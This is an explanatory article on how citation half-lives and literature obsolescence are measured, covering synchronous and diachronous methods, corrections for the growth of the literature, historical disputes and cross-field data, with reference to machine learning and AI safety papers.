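# How fast machine learning and AI safety papers stop being cited, and whether that measures lost knowledge

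## What a citation half-life is and how it is calculated

Each entry in a scientific paper's reference list counts as a citation of an earlier work. Most citations go to recent work. A typical paper receives more citations each year for the first few years, then fewer, and many papers eventually receive almost none. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, call this decline obsolescence, or ageing, and usually express its speed as a citation half-life, the time that covers half of the citations.

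Librarians wanted such a number early on to help them decide which volumes to keep. The same calculation applies to papers on machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and on AI safety, which aims to make AI systems safe or to assess their dangers. In these fields, it is relevant to whether safety papers fall out of use faster than papers that aim to improve performance, and whether a paper that nobody cites any more has stopped being useful.

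In its strict sense, "obsolescence" means only that a paper becomes less likely to be cited as it gets older, although the word seems to imply that the paper's knowledge has lost value too. Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, complained that authors used the term constantly and very rarely defined it. *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (2022) also says that the term refers to less frequent use, not to a lower value as a source of knowledge.

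### Citation age, looking backward and looking forward

Every measure of ageing starts from citation age, which is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the paper it cites. When a 2025 paper cites a 2019 paper, the citation age is six years. This measure is imprecise because databases generally use years rather than full dates. A one-month gap between December 2024 and January 2025 counts as one year, and so does a 23-month gap between January 2024 and December 2025.

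A synchronous (backward-looking) measure looks at the spread of ages among the works that a set of papers cited in one year. A diachronous (forward-looking) measure counts the citations that papers published in one year receive in each later year. Line and Sandison's review is the usual source for both names, and it also had a third, "diasynchronous". *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007) uses that third name for its own method, which repeats the synchronous measurement for every year from 1900 to 2004 to track how the result changes.

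Most studies look backward because it is more practical. Traag (2022) notes in *Citation models and research evaluation* that a synchronous study needs only the year printed in each reference, whereas a diachronous study has to link every reference to the exact paper it points to. A diachronous half-life also applies only to a stated period of observation, because nobody knows the final total while a paper is still collecting citations. Suppose a paper from 2015 collects 1, 5, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 citations in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. It receives the twentieth of its 40 citations in the fourth year, so its diachronous half-life is about 3.9 years. Counting only to the end of 2019 would give 27 citations and a half-life of 2.9 years.

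The two directions need not agree even for the same literature, since a growing number of papers pulls them apart.

### One reference list, several answers

Take an invented journal, A, whose 2025 issues contain twenty references in all:

| Citation age (years) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of references | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

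Four common synchronous statistics come straight out of this list.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean citation age | sum of all ages (134) divided by 20 | 6.7 years |
| Median citation age | age of the middle reference; the 10th and 11th both have age 3 | 3 years |
| Price's index | references no more than five years old (14) divided by 20 | 70% |
| Share older than ten years | references of age 11 or more (4) divided by 20 | 20% |

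The mean is more than twice the median because reference lists contain many young references and a few very old ones, which raise the mean. Without the single 41-year-old reference, the mean falls to 4.9 years, while the median stays at 3. Larivière and colleagues report both figures for this reason, and they compute each for references up to 100 years old and again for references up to 20 years old. They use cut-offs partly because their records contained errors, such as papers supposedly published in the year "15" or "1397". They concede that the choice of cut-off is arbitrary.

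The mean also depends on whether references are averaged within each paper first or pooled. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) averages within each paper, so that a 2022 paper with one reference from 2010 and one from 2020 scores 7 years, and then compares groups of papers. Pooling all references gives more weight to papers with long reference lists. Suppose journal A published just two articles in 2025, one containing the five oldest references and the other the remaining fifteen. Their means are 18.8 and 2.7 years, which average 10.7, but the pooled mean is still 6.7.

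Price's index is named after Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of citation studies, who wanted to distinguish fast-growing fields with an intense research front from slower ones. Unlike the other statistics, it is higher when references are younger. Shares from two studies are comparable only if they use the same age bands. Traag defines the index more loosely, as the share of references younger than some number of years, and counting references "younger than five" instead of "five or younger" lowers journal A's index from 70% to 65%. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) sorts references into bands of 0–7, 8–19 and at least 20 years, which for journal A gives 75%, 15% and 10%.

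### The half-lives in the Journal Citation Reports

Many published half-lives come from the Journal Citation Reports, annual statistics on academic journals sold by the company Clarivate. The citing half-life is the median age of the citations a journal gives in a single year, and the cited half-life is the median age of the citations it receives in that year. According to Clarivate's *Refresh of the Journal Citation Reports data*, the cited half-life first appeared in 1978 and the citing half-life in 1982. Until the 2017 data, the reports printed any value above ten years as ">10", so older figures for slow fields don't show how far above ten years the half-life was.

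Both half-lives are synchronous. The cited half-life uses one year's citations to everything the journal has ever published, rather than following a group of articles through time. It is easy to misclassify because some papers, including *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals*, equate "synchronous" with references made and "diachronous" with citations received.

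Clarivate counts the current year as a full year when it calculates a half-life, but that year counts as zero in citation age, so Clarivate's half-lives exceed the median citation age by up to a year. Its *Cited Half-Life* gives an example for 2015 in which reaching half of all citations takes every citation to papers from 2012 to 2015 and 60% of the citations to papers from 2011. The four full years plus 0.6 give a half-life of 4.6 years, while the median citation age is four years, the age of a 2015 citation to a 2011 paper.

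Journal A has 20 references, so its citing half-life is the number of years needed to count back through the ten most recent. Eight references are aged 0, 1 or 2, which accounts for three years. Reaching ten takes two of the three references aged 3, which adds two-thirds of a year. The citing half-life is therefore 3 + 2/3, or about 3.7 years, while the median citation age for the same references is 3 years.

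Suppose that eight of the twenty references go to another journal, B, with ages 1, 2, 4, 4, 7, 8, 11 and 20, and that nobody else cites B in 2025. Half of these eight citations are to papers from the five years 2021 to 2025, so B's cited half-life is 5.0 years. (Clarivate would not publish this figure, because it requires at least 100 citations in the year.) A's half-life describes the age of the work that A cites, while B's describes the age of B's papers when they are cited.

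### From a yearly rate to a half-life

The term "half-life" comes from nuclear physics, where it describes exponential decay, in which a quantity loses the same fraction of what remains in every equal stretch of time. In 1944 the librarian Charles Gosnell applied the idea to books. For *Obsolescence of Books in College Libraries*, he counted how many titles on three lists of books recommended to college libraries came from each year of publication. If a list holds 100 titles that are 23 years old and 90 that are 24 years old, the yearly rate of obsolescence is 10%. At the same rate, there will be 81 titles that are 25 years old and about 73 that are 26 years old, so the drop in titles gets smaller each year.

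In symbols, the number of citations at age t is

n(t) = n₀ × e^(−rt)

where n₀ is the number at the start, r is the yearly rate of decay and e is about 2.718. The half-life T is the age at which n(t) has fallen to half of n₀. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 1/2 and taking natural logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

A rate of 0.10 a year means a half-life of 6.9 years, and a rate of 0.35 means 2.0 years.

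The rate r in this formula is continuous, like continuously compounded interest. Gosnell's percentage is the drop from one year to the next, and a yearly drop w converts exactly to r = −ln(1 − w). Using w directly as r makes little difference when the rate is small. For a 10% yearly drop, the exact half-life is 6.6 years and the approximation gives 6.9. For a 30% drop, the figures are 1.9 and 2.3 years, a difference that matters in a fast field. In one of Gosnell's lists, the rate was 4.0% for the classics and 12.9% for chemistry and physics, which convert to half-lives of about 17 and 5 years.

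An exponential curve is convenient because the half-life determines all of it. A quarter of the references remain after two half-lives and an eighth after three, and the mean age is always 1.44 times the half-life. Real reference lists do not follow this curve, and the invented journal A shows where they differ from it. Journal A's half-life is 3.67 years, so an exponential curve would put 17% of its references in the current year, but only 5% are there. References older than ten years fall beyond the first eleven calendar years, which is three half-lives. The curve would leave an eighth of the references, or 12.5%, in that range, but journal A has 20%.

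### Why the curve rises before it falls

Very young references are usually scarce, as in the example, because authors need time to find a paper, do their own work with it and publish the result. Burton and Green measured this delay in *Technical Reports in Physics Literature* (1961). They found 335 citations to technical reports, the informal papers that laboratories issue themselves, in the January to June 1959 issues of two American physics journals. Ten of the cited reports dated from 1959, 57 from 1958, 69 from 1957, 48 each from 1956 and 1955, and 28 from 1954, with declining numbers from earlier years. Burton and Green described the curve as a growth function with a half-life of 1.0 year multiplied by a decay function with a half-life of 2.1 years. They attributed the growth part to the time authors needed to use a report and publish new work.

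They put the median age of the cited reports at 2.4 years, against 4.6 for physics literature as a whole. In their table, the halfway point falls among the reports from 1956, which makes the median citation age 3 in whole years. Clarivate's rule gives 3.6 for the same counts. Because this literature is so young, the choice of convention can raise the result by half, from 2.4 years to 3.6.

Gosnell had found the same rise and fall in his book lists, where the most common publication year was always within three years of the list's date. He attributed this to the delay before reviews appeared and scholars accepted a book. He couldn't fit any standard curve to the whole pattern, so he dropped the rising part and fitted the exponential only to what came after the peak. Many later half-lives are calculated the same way, so they leave out the time before the decline begins.

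The hump also appears in forward-looking data. *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025) compares eight major journals. Citations per paper grow fastest about two to four years after publication, and for most of the journals growth has nearly stopped by 10 to 12 years.

Even after the peak, the rate of decline need not be constant. *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence* found that readers' requests at a reference library declined only approximately exponentially, and at different rates for different kinds of reader and search. Traag's review reports that one forward-looking model fits an exponential well only from the third year after publication, and that several studies get a better fit from a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the ages follow a bell curve. A lognormal curve rises quickly to a peak and then declines with a long tail. Because its rate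 of decline changes with age, a half-life gives the age within which half of the citations fall, but half of the rest will not necessarily fall in the next interval of the same length.

### Where the term came from

Textbooks and papers usually credit the half-life of literature to Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures*. Burton, a librarian, and Kebler, a physicist, set out to test whether the comparison with radioactivity held. They first defined the half-life as the time in which half of the currently published literature becomes obsolete. They could not measure this, because it would require an agreed meaning of "obsolete" and thirty or forty years of waiting. They therefore redefined it as the time during which half of the currently active literature was published. This is a synchronous median, which they could compute for nine fields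 from existing reference counts.

They were uneasy about the term "half-life" because a radioactive atom turns into something else when it decays, whereas literature, they wrote, "simply becomes unused, but not unusable". They added that an isotope's half-life is a property of the substance, while a literature's half-life may change as its subject changes. They concluded that the analogy had "some validity" but that the choice of term was possibly unfortunate.

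Burton and Kebler did not invent the term either. Száva-Kováts makes the fullest case for this in *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence* (2002) and in a longer Hungarian version, *A szakirodalom-avulás „felezési idő" mutatószámának a Burton-Kebler szerzőpároshoz való kötése* (2002), which reprints the early passages. In 1944 Gosnell used radioactive decay as an analogy and calculated that a collection with a 5% yearly rate has a half-life of about fourteen years. At a Washington conference in 1958, the physicist J. D. Bernal distinguished two half-lives in *The Transmission of Scientific Information*. His "true" half-life, now called diachronous, was the time after publication that covers half of all the uses of a piece of information. His "back" half-life, now called synchronous, was the time, counted back from a given date, that covers half of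 the references made. Bernal thought the true half-life extremely difficult to evaluate, and gave rough values only for the back half-life, about two years for physics and fifteen for biology.

Száva-Kováts is plainly right that the term "half-life" was in use before Burton and Kebler's 1960 article, as *The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature* (1970) had already noted. He also claims that Burton withdrew the term altogether, based on a footnote in Burton and Green's 1961 article which says that the figure "more properly should be referred to as the median age". Száva-Kováts counted 118 citations to the 1960 article up to 2000 and eight to the 1961 one, none of which mentioned the footnote. But "withdrew" is a little strong, because on the same page Burton and Green still write of half-lives for the growth and decay functions they fitted to the curve, and use "median age" only for the midpoint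 of the citations themselves.

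## Why a fast-growing literature looks short-lived

The ages of the papers in a reference list depend on how willing authors are to cite old papers and on how many old papers there are. In a fast-growing literature, many more papers come out each year than the year before, so reference lists contain mostly recent work even if authors have no preference for it.

Suppose a field's output doubles every two years and its authors choose references at random from everything the field has published. Half of its papers are less than two years old, and so are half of the references. The synchronous half-life is therefore two years, even though authors are as likely to cite any given old paper as any given new one.

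### Adding growth to ageing

Authors usually do prefer newer papers, so the age of the papers they cite depends on two rates. The growth rate, g, is the yearly exponential rate at which the number of papers increases. The ageing rate, d, is the yearly rate at which a paper's chance of being cited falls, after correcting for growth. We assume for now that both are constant.

In any year, authors choose from a citable pool, meaning all the earlier papers that they could plausibly cite. Papers of age a come from a time when yearly output was smaller by a factor of e^(−ga). Each of them has e^(−da) times a new paper's chance of citation. The number of references to papers of age a is therefore proportional to

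e^(−ga) × e^(−da) = e^(−(g + d)a)

The share of references falls exponentially with age at the rate g + d, so the synchronous half-life is ln 2/(g + d) and the mean citation age is 1/(g + d).

Following a single paper forward gives a different result. Suppose that N papers appear this year and that each has L references, a length that never changes. Of these N × L references, a fraction (g + d)e^(−(g + d)a) goes to papers of age a, and N × e^(−ga) papers of that age share them. Dividing references by papers gives

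citations per paper at age a = L × (g + d) × e^(−da)

Only e^(−da) changes with age, so citations to a single paper decay at rate d alone and the diachronous half-life is ln 2/d. Egghe and Rousseau (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, impact, growth and utilization*, describe how growth produces more papers that could cite an old one, but also more competitors for a place in each reference list. With steady growth and reference lists of constant length, these two effects cancel exactly.

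The table compares two literatures with the same ageing rate, d = 0.10, and 30 references in every paper. The slower one grows about as fast as science as a whole, and the faster one grows at a rate closer to that of machine learning.

| | g = 0.04 | g = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for yearly output to double | 17.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Synchronous half-life | 5.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Mean citation age | 7.1 years | 2.3 years |
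| References more than ten years old | 25% | 1% |
| Diachronous half-life | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Citations per paper over its lifetime | 42 | 129 |

The last row is the sum of a paper's citations over all ages, L × (g + d)/d. In a growing literature, the average paper eventually receives more citations than it makes. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) explains that total citations and total references still match at any given date because recent papers have not yet collected their share. Growth increases the number of citations a paper receives but does not change how fast they decline.

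The faster literature would have a half-life of only 2.1 years even if its papers didn't age at all, so a short half-life doesn't confirm the common assumption that papers in fast-developing fields age faster. Fast growth also makes real differences in ageing harder to see. If d doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, the synchronous half-life would fall from 5.0 to 2.9 years in the slower literature, but only from 1.6 to 1.3 years in the faster one.

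### The dispute over Line's correction

In *The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature*, Line proposed a way to correct for growth. He distinguished apparent obsolescence, the decay seen in reference lists, from the "real" obsolescence that remains after the correction. As Egghe and Rousseau describe it, his method multiplies two yearly factors, A and G. A is the number of citations at one age divided by the number at the age one year younger, and G is one year's output of papers divided by the previous year's. In the faster literature above, A is 0.651 and G is 1.391. Their product, D, is 0.905, so a paper's chance of citation falls by 9.5% a year and the corrected half-life is 6.9 years. This is equivalent to subtracting g from g + d.

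In an editorial note that Vickery added to the article, a referee pointed out that D describes how the likelihood of use declines with age. Egghe and Rousseau add that the half-life formula works only when D is below 1. If A is 0.98 and G is 1.1, D is 1.078 and the corrected half-life is −9.2 years. A negative half-life is meaningless as a length of time, but it indicates that older papers in that literature are more likely to be cited than newer ones.

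Later that year, Brookes (1970), in *The Growth, Utility, and Obsolescence of Scientific Periodical Literature*, called Line's technique questionable and impractical, partly because of sampling error. Sampling error is a serious problem in a fast-growing field because the correction subtracts one large estimated rate from another. If the uncorrected half-life is 1.6 years and the true growth rate is 0.38 rather than 0.33, the ageing rate is 0.05 instead of 0.10, and the corrected half-life is 13.9 years instead of 6.9. A 15% error in the growth rate of the slower literature would only move the corrected half-life from 6.9 to 7.4 years.

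Brookes also objected that Vickery's analysis left out growth in the number of contributors, the people who write and cite papers. According to INFLIBNET's textbook chapter *Obsolescence factor*, he argued that the obsolescence rate stays constant if the literature and its contributors grow at the same rate. The derivation above gives the same result for a single paper. If the number of references that authors make each year grows at a rate k, citations to a single paper fall at g + d − k. This rate equals d when k equals g, and is higher than d when the literature grows faster than the number of references.

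In *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence*, Sandison argued that an uncorrected half-life fails a simple test of suitability, as do Brookes's own ageing and utility factors. He preferred to count uses per item. Suppose this year's papers cite the 1,000 papers from two years ago 3,000 times and the 500 papers from twelve years ago 1,000 times. The raw count drops by two-thirds, but citations per paper drop by only a third, from 3 to 2. Sandison called the yearly fall in citations per paper the item-citation decay rate, which corresponds to d. In library data, he found some negative decay rates for historical searches, meaning that in those cases readers were more likely to consult an older item than a newer one.

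Sandison's method doesn't assume steady growth, because it uses the actual number of papers from each year. Egghe and Rousseau later proved that correcting a citation curve for growth in this general way gives the same curve as dividing citations by publications, apart from a scaling factor. Line's correction and Sandison's rates are therefore closely related mathematically. Brookes, Sandison and Line still disagreed about whether literature ages at all. According to *The Aging of Scientific Literature*, Brookes proposed systematic exponential ageing, Sandison presented patterns of use with no ageing, and Line pointed out how difficult ageing is to demonstrate.

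### Nakamoto's comparison of the two directions

In *Synchronous and Diachronous Citation Distributions* (1988), Nakamoto compared the two directions using the Science Citation Index, a database of references in scientific journals, for 1961 to 1984. For each citing year, he calculated the percentage of citations that went to papers from each earlier year. The percentages for citations made in 1982 (synchronous data) nearly matched those for papers published in 1961 and followed forward (diachronous data), and he concluded that synchronous data could replace diachronous data.

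The curves look very different without the percentages. Simkin and Roychowdhury read from Nakamoto's graphs that ten-year-old papers receive a third as many citations as two-year-old papers in a synchronous count. When they followed papers from a single year, citations fell by a factor of only 1.3 between the same two ages. Growth in the literature explains the difference, since the number of papers grew by a factor of 2.3 in those eight years and 1.3 × 2.3 is almost exactly 3.

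Converted to yearly rates, these figures are about 0.137 for g + d, 0.104 for g and 0.033 for d. The half-life would be about 5 years looking backward and 21 years looking forward. The 21-year figure is probably too long. Nakamoto notes that the index grew partly because its publisher became more active, and when a database starts to cover more citing journals, old papers seem to receive more citations than before.

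Nakamoto's curves agree, but both include the effect of growth. If a paper's citations fall at rate d and the yearly total grows at rate g, the paper's share of that total falls at g + d, the same rate as in a reference list. His result shows that the mix of ages in reference lists stayed stable, so one year's list can stand in for a paper's changing share of citations. Getting d from either curve requires also dividing by the number of papers.

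### When the assumptions fail

*A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) finds that the average length of reference lists has grown roughly linearly. Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, worked out the effect of exponential growth. For physics, they measured yearly growth of 4.6% in the number of papers and 2% in references per paper. The extra references slow the rate at which citations to each paper decline from d to d − 0.02. With d at 0.10, the diachronous half-life rises from 6.9 to 8.7 years, while the synchronous half-life doesn't change.

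*On the influence of growth on obsolescence* (Egghe, 1993) uses exponential models of growth and ageing to prove that faster growth increases synchronous obsolescence but reduces diachronous obsolescence. *On the influence of production on utilization functions* (Egghe, Rao and Rousseau, 1995) gives a shorter proof and shows that both effects reverse when output declines.

The second effect seems to conflict with the derivation above, in which growth does not change the diachronous rate. One assumption that produces it is that a new paper's chance of citing a particular old one depends only on the old paper's age, not on how many other papers could be cited. Citations to a paper then fall at d − g, but reference lists have to lengthen at the rate g. At g = 0.33, they would lengthen by 39% every year, which no real field could sustain for long. If the length of reference lists is limited,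 newer papers take places that older ones would have had, and most of the effect disappears.

The derivation also assumes a closed field, whose papers cite only one another. Golosovsky and Solomon make the same assumption when they set the citations that a field's papers receive equal to the references that those papers make. For a small specialty within a larger field, g in the backward-looking formula should be the growth rate of the literature it cites. AI safety papers cite machine learning in general, for example, so the ages of their references depend partly on how fast that larger literature grows. Citations to the specialty's own papers also depend on how many outsiders cite them, so the growth rate of the literature citing the specialty need not match that of the literature it cites.

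Growth is not always steady either. In *The Time Dimension of Science*, Yin and Wang (2017) found that the age distribution of references made in 1955 had two dips, around publication years 1942 and 1919. Few papers appeared during the world wars, so there was less to cite from those years. A reader who ignored this might conclude from the curve that wartime papers had aged unusually badly.

The formula also doesn't hold for a young field, because it assumes a supply of papers going back indefinitely. If the slower literature in the table had begun ten years ago and cited only its own papers, its synchronous half-life would be 3.4 years rather than 5.0. The half-life would then lengthen as the field got older, even if g and d stayed the same. Traag argues similarly that simple exponential growth is enough to explain why the average reference age has increased across science as a whole.

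Exponential ageing is probably the weakest assumption. Egghe and Rao (1992), in *Citation age data and the obsolescence function*, found that the ageing factor varies with time, which they concluded jeopardises its usefulness as a measure. Redner, in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, found that the number of references in the Physical Review journals fell exponentially with the age of the cited paper. But citations to a paper followed a power law, falling roughly in proportion to 1/age between 2 and 20 years. Under that law, citations take 2 years to halve from age 2 but 10 years to halve from age 10, so no single d describes them.

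Yin and Wang offer an explanation for this mismatch. In their review of earlier studies, twelve of the seventeen that fitted a curve to reference ages favoured an exponential or a variant of it. They then used the Web of Science, a large citation database, to look both back from papers to their references and forward to their later citations. Once they removed the effect of growth, a lognormal curve fitted best in both directions. Growth multiplies that curve by an exponential, which dominates its shape at high ages. Some of the exponential decay that bibliometricians had measured since 1960 therefore came from the growth of the literature.

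Lognormal ageing also slows as papers get older, so the growing supply of references can eventually outweigh it. Papers from 1970 received 7.87% more citations in 2013 than in 2006, and Yin and Wang found similar upward tails for nearly every publication year they checked. They show that if the number of papers grows exponentially, the number of new references per available paper rises only as fast as reference lists lengthen. The upward tail therefore comes from longer lists rather than from the number of papers alone.

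Despite these failures, it is possible to convert between the two directions with good yearly data. Yin and Wang took the share of references that went to papers from 1980 in each later year and multiplied it by the total number of references made that year. The result matched those papers' actual citation history, including its upward tail. The calculation is essentially bookkeeping, so it does not require steady growth or exponential ageing.

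### Whether new papers crowd out old ones

In the derivation, growth changes the ages in reference lists while d stays the same. But growth could also raise d. Researchers have limited time to read, so new papers might displace old ones they would otherwise have used. This effect would be causal, and it would remain even after a perfect correction for the size of the literature.

Egghe and Rousseau conclude that growth can influence ageing but does not cause it. They compare an average of yearly ageing patterns with an average that gives more weight to years with more papers. If the pattern is the same every year, the weighting makes no difference. Their proof takes each year's ageing pattern as given, so it does not settle the question of crowding out.

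Traag reviews evidence that papers have been losing attention faster, and reports that the trend disappears when time is measured in papers published rather than in years. That fits crowding out, because a paper's loss of attention would then depend on how many newer papers had appeared. But rapidly changing techniques could also explain why papers lose attention faster as a field grows, since they could both make old papers less useful and attract more researchers.

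In *The Memory of Science*, Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) built a model that included crowding out and compared it with data on 32.6 million English-language articles and reviews from 1965 to 2012, which contained 837 million references. In the natural sciences, the number of papers grew by 3.3% a year and references per paper by 1.8%. The total number of references grew by 5.6% a year, doubling about every 12 years. As a result, the share of science papers with no citations after five years fell from roughly 30% for those published in 1980 to roughly 10% for those published in 2005.

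They then plotted the full distribution of reference ages at ten-year intervals from 1970 to 2010. In the natural sciences, the curves for different years crossed at an age of about 6 years, and the cumulative curves crossed again at about 50. The share of references younger than about 6 years or older than about 50 shrank, while the share in between grew by about 24%. The social sciences and the humanities showed the same pattern, but the second crossing came at about 20 years in the social sciences and about 40 in the humanities.

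The share of the youngest references fell, which conflicts with the expectation that growth makes reference lists ever younger. Steady growth keeps the lists young but gives no reason for them to get younger over time. The mean citation age alone would have hidden this pattern, since it rose in the natural sciences and fell in the other two groups. Pan and colleagues suggest that researchers overwhelmed by new papers may wait for citation counts to show which ones deserve attention. For the oldest papers, they suggest that new disciplines have few founding works to cite. Both explanations are plausible, but the age distributions alone cannot confirm them.

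Their model starts with ten papers and adds a larger batch in each period, which stands for about a year. A new paper chooses some references directly and copies others from the reference lists of the papers it has chosen. For the direct choices, the chance of picking an earlier paper is proportional to

(7 + c) × n⁵

where c is the number of citations the paper already has and n is the number of papers published in the same period as it. The first factor favours papers that are already popular. The second is the crowding-out term, which favours newer papers because they belong to larger batches.

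When n grows at 3.3% a period, n⁵ grows at 16.5%. If two papers have equally many citations, the older one's relative chance of selection falls at that rate for each period of age difference. Before accounting for popularity and copying, d is therefore 5g, or 0.165. Having fewer old papers to cite adds only another 0.033. Copying has the opposite effect, because papers in other papers' reference lists tend to be older.

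The model reproduced both crossing points, at about 8 and 45 periods. Pan and colleagues then disturbed it to see what would change:

- They doubled the share of copied references from one in five to two in five, to imitate the arrival of online journals with clickable references. Very recent and very old papers both lost references to those in between, and citations became more unequal.
- They raised the yearly growth of reference lists from 1.3% to 1.9%. Reference ages shifted in the same way, but citations became more equal.
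- They stopped the growth in the number of papers. Citations received fell suddenly and inequality rose suddenly, from which they concluded that growth is necessary to sustain the citation of recent work.

The first result contradicts a 2008 study by Evans, which linked online access to a stronger focus on recent papers. Pan and colleagues suggest that the effect Evans found was small compared with the opposing effect of growth. Their model leaves out reputation, collaboration, self-citation and differences in paper quality, so this comparison is only suggestive.

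The experiment that stopped growth is even weaker evidence that crowding out happens in real science, because the model's n⁵ term favours newer papers only while batches are growing. Pan and colleagues chose the power of 5 to control how fast papers age in the model. Their simulations show that crowding out can produce realistic citation curves, but a model with a fixed ageing rate might produce similar ones.

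## Reference lists in the established sciences

Most established sciences grow by only a few percent a year, which makes their reference lists a useful baseline for machine learning. Half of the citations in these sciences are typically to work published in the previous five to ten years, and that period has grown longer in most of them since about 1970.

### Half-lives across the sciences

The broadest figures come from the Journal Citation Reports. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, collected the yearly cited half-lives of 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013 and gave more weight to journals that published more papers. The mean was 6.5 years and rose by 0.13 years per year, or about two years over the period. The 4,937 journals with a half-life for every year had a mean of 7.1 years and the same rise. The others, many of which joined the reports after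 1997, had a mean of 5.1 years, which rose by 0.19 years per year.

The reports listed about 17.5% of these half-lives only as ">10". Davis and Cochran entered them as 11, which makes the slowest fields look faster than they are, but leaving them out barely changed the yearly rise. A bigger problem is that a young journal's half-life, like a young field's, can lengthen simply because the journal ages. A journal founded in 1990 had seven years of back issues in 1997 and 23 in 2013. This probably explains some of the faster rise among the newer journals, and perhaps a little of the rise among the rest.

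For the 4,937 journals with complete records, the half-life rose in 209 of 229 subject categories (91%). These are some of the categories:

| Subject category | Mean cited half-life (years) | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 5.58 | +0.09 |
| Particle physics | 5.93 | +0.12 |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 6.63 | +0.16 |
| Artificial intelligence | 6.91 | +0.10 |
| Energy and fuels | 7.18 | −0.11 |
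| Chemistry, multidisciplinary | 7.24 | −0.07 |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 8.12 | +0.07 |
| Economics | 8.69 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | 9.91 | +0.03 |
| History | 10.73 | +0.02 |

Most engineering and chemistry categories did not fall, although Davis and Cochran report that these two fields went against the trend. Of the 14 categories whose names begin with "Engineering", nine rose and four fell. Of the seven that begin with "Chemistry", five rose and two fell. The two fields do account for most of the 20 categories that fell.

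Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the past*, compared the reports' half-lives for whole subject categories in 2003 and 2013 and found a similar pattern. The half-life rose from 6.6 to 8.9 years in ocean engineering, for instance, but fell from 9.8 to 9.0 in mechanics. The average rose by only 0.3 years over the decade, from 7.2 to 7.5, according to *Reviving the past* (2015), an earlier analysis by the same group. Davis and Cochran's rate would give a rise of 1.3 years. One likely reason for the difference is that a category's figure includes every journal listed that year, and many journals with short half-lives joined the reports between 2008 and 2010. Davis and Cochran's model followed each journal separately, so these additions did not lower its trend.

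### The share of older references

In *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), Verstak, Acharya and colleagues at Google studied the references papers make rather than the citations journals receive. They used Google Scholar's records of English-language journals and conferences to calculate the share of each year's citations, from 1990 to 2013, that went to articles at least ten years old. By 2013 the share was 36%, a relative increase of 28% since 1990, and it had risen in 231 of 261 subject categories. The 1990 column below is calculated from the 2013 shares and the changes they report.

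| Area | 1990 | 2013 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities, literature and arts | 43% | 51% | +18% |
| Business, economics and management | 29% | 46% | +56% |
| Social sciences | 33% | 43% | +31% |
| Physics and mathematics | 31% | 40% | +29% |
| Life and earth sciences | 29% | 39% | +36% |
| Engineering | 33% | 34% | +3% |
| Chemical and material sciences | 32% | 33% | +2% |
| Health and medical sciences | 25% | 33% | +30% |
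| Computer science | 20% | 28% | +39% |
| All articles | 28% | 36% | +28% |

If citation ages followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 6.5 years, 34% of citations would be to work at least ten years old, so Google's data and the Journal Citation Reports are roughly consistent on the age of citations. They are less consistent for computing, because computer science has the smallest share of older references in the table, but Davis and Cochran's half-life for artificial intelligence journals is close to the average for all journals. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which Verstak and colleagues included and the journal half-lives leave out. Half-lives from journals alone may therefore make citations in computing look older than they are.

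Martín-Martín and colleagues complain that Verstak and colleagues did not state how many journals, articles and citations they processed, and did not release the data for each category. The sample is also limited to journals and conferences that published at least 100 articles between 2009 and 2013, so the figures for 1990 come entirely from publications that were still running two decades later.

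*Does knowledge have a half-life?* (Chow, Tateishi and colleagues, 2023) is a much smaller study, prompted by a peer reviewer who called a 2005 article "old" and asked for a newer one. It sampled up to five research articles a year, from 1996 to 2020, in each of five leading medical journals and three general science journals, and recorded 17,895 references from 726 articles. In the medical journals, the mean citation age was 7.15 years and 24% of references were at least ten years old. In the general science journals, the mean was 7.89 years and 28% were at least ten years old.

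Chow and colleagues had expected older references to become rarer. Instead, the mean citation age rose by 0.055 years per year, which they considered too little to matter in practice. It rose by 0.122 in the medical journals and fell by 0.018 in the general ones. With fewer than four articles per journal per year, a couple of papers on a new topic could easily move a year's average. The sample also covers only prestigious journals and leaves out references in methods sections, where authors often cite standard techniques. Both could explain why the sample's share of older references is lower than Google's. Chow and colleagues worry that science is losing old knowledge, but acknowledge that their design could not show why authors chose their references.

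An average for medicine also combines specialties in which "recent" means very different things. In a study described by BMJ Group, the references that medical authors called "recent" had a median age of around two years in critical care, infectious diseases and genetics, but between 8.5 and 14 years in nephrology, veterinary medicine and dentistry. These figures cover only references with that label, so they are not half-lives.

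### A century of change

Larivière and colleagues measured citation ages for every year from 1900 to 2004 and found that the rise started well before 1990. The median citation age in the natural sciences and engineering was about 4.5 years in 1955, changed little until 1970 and then climbed to more than 7 years by 2004. In medicine it rose only from 4.5 to 5.5. Much of the increase in the natural sciences and engineering came from references to papers between 21 and 50 years old, whose share more than doubled after the early 1970s. References to papers more than 50 years old became rarer in both groups, as Pan and colleagues also found later.

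The mean fell from 1945 to about 1975, then rose in the natural sciences and engineering but stayed roughly level in medicine. A researcher who looked only at the mean would therefore date the turning point later.

Both world wars noticeably raised the average age of cited papers, because authors had fewer new papers to cite. This is good evidence that the supply of new papers affects citation ages, since scientists are unlikely to have suddenly started preferring older research in 1914 and again in 1939.

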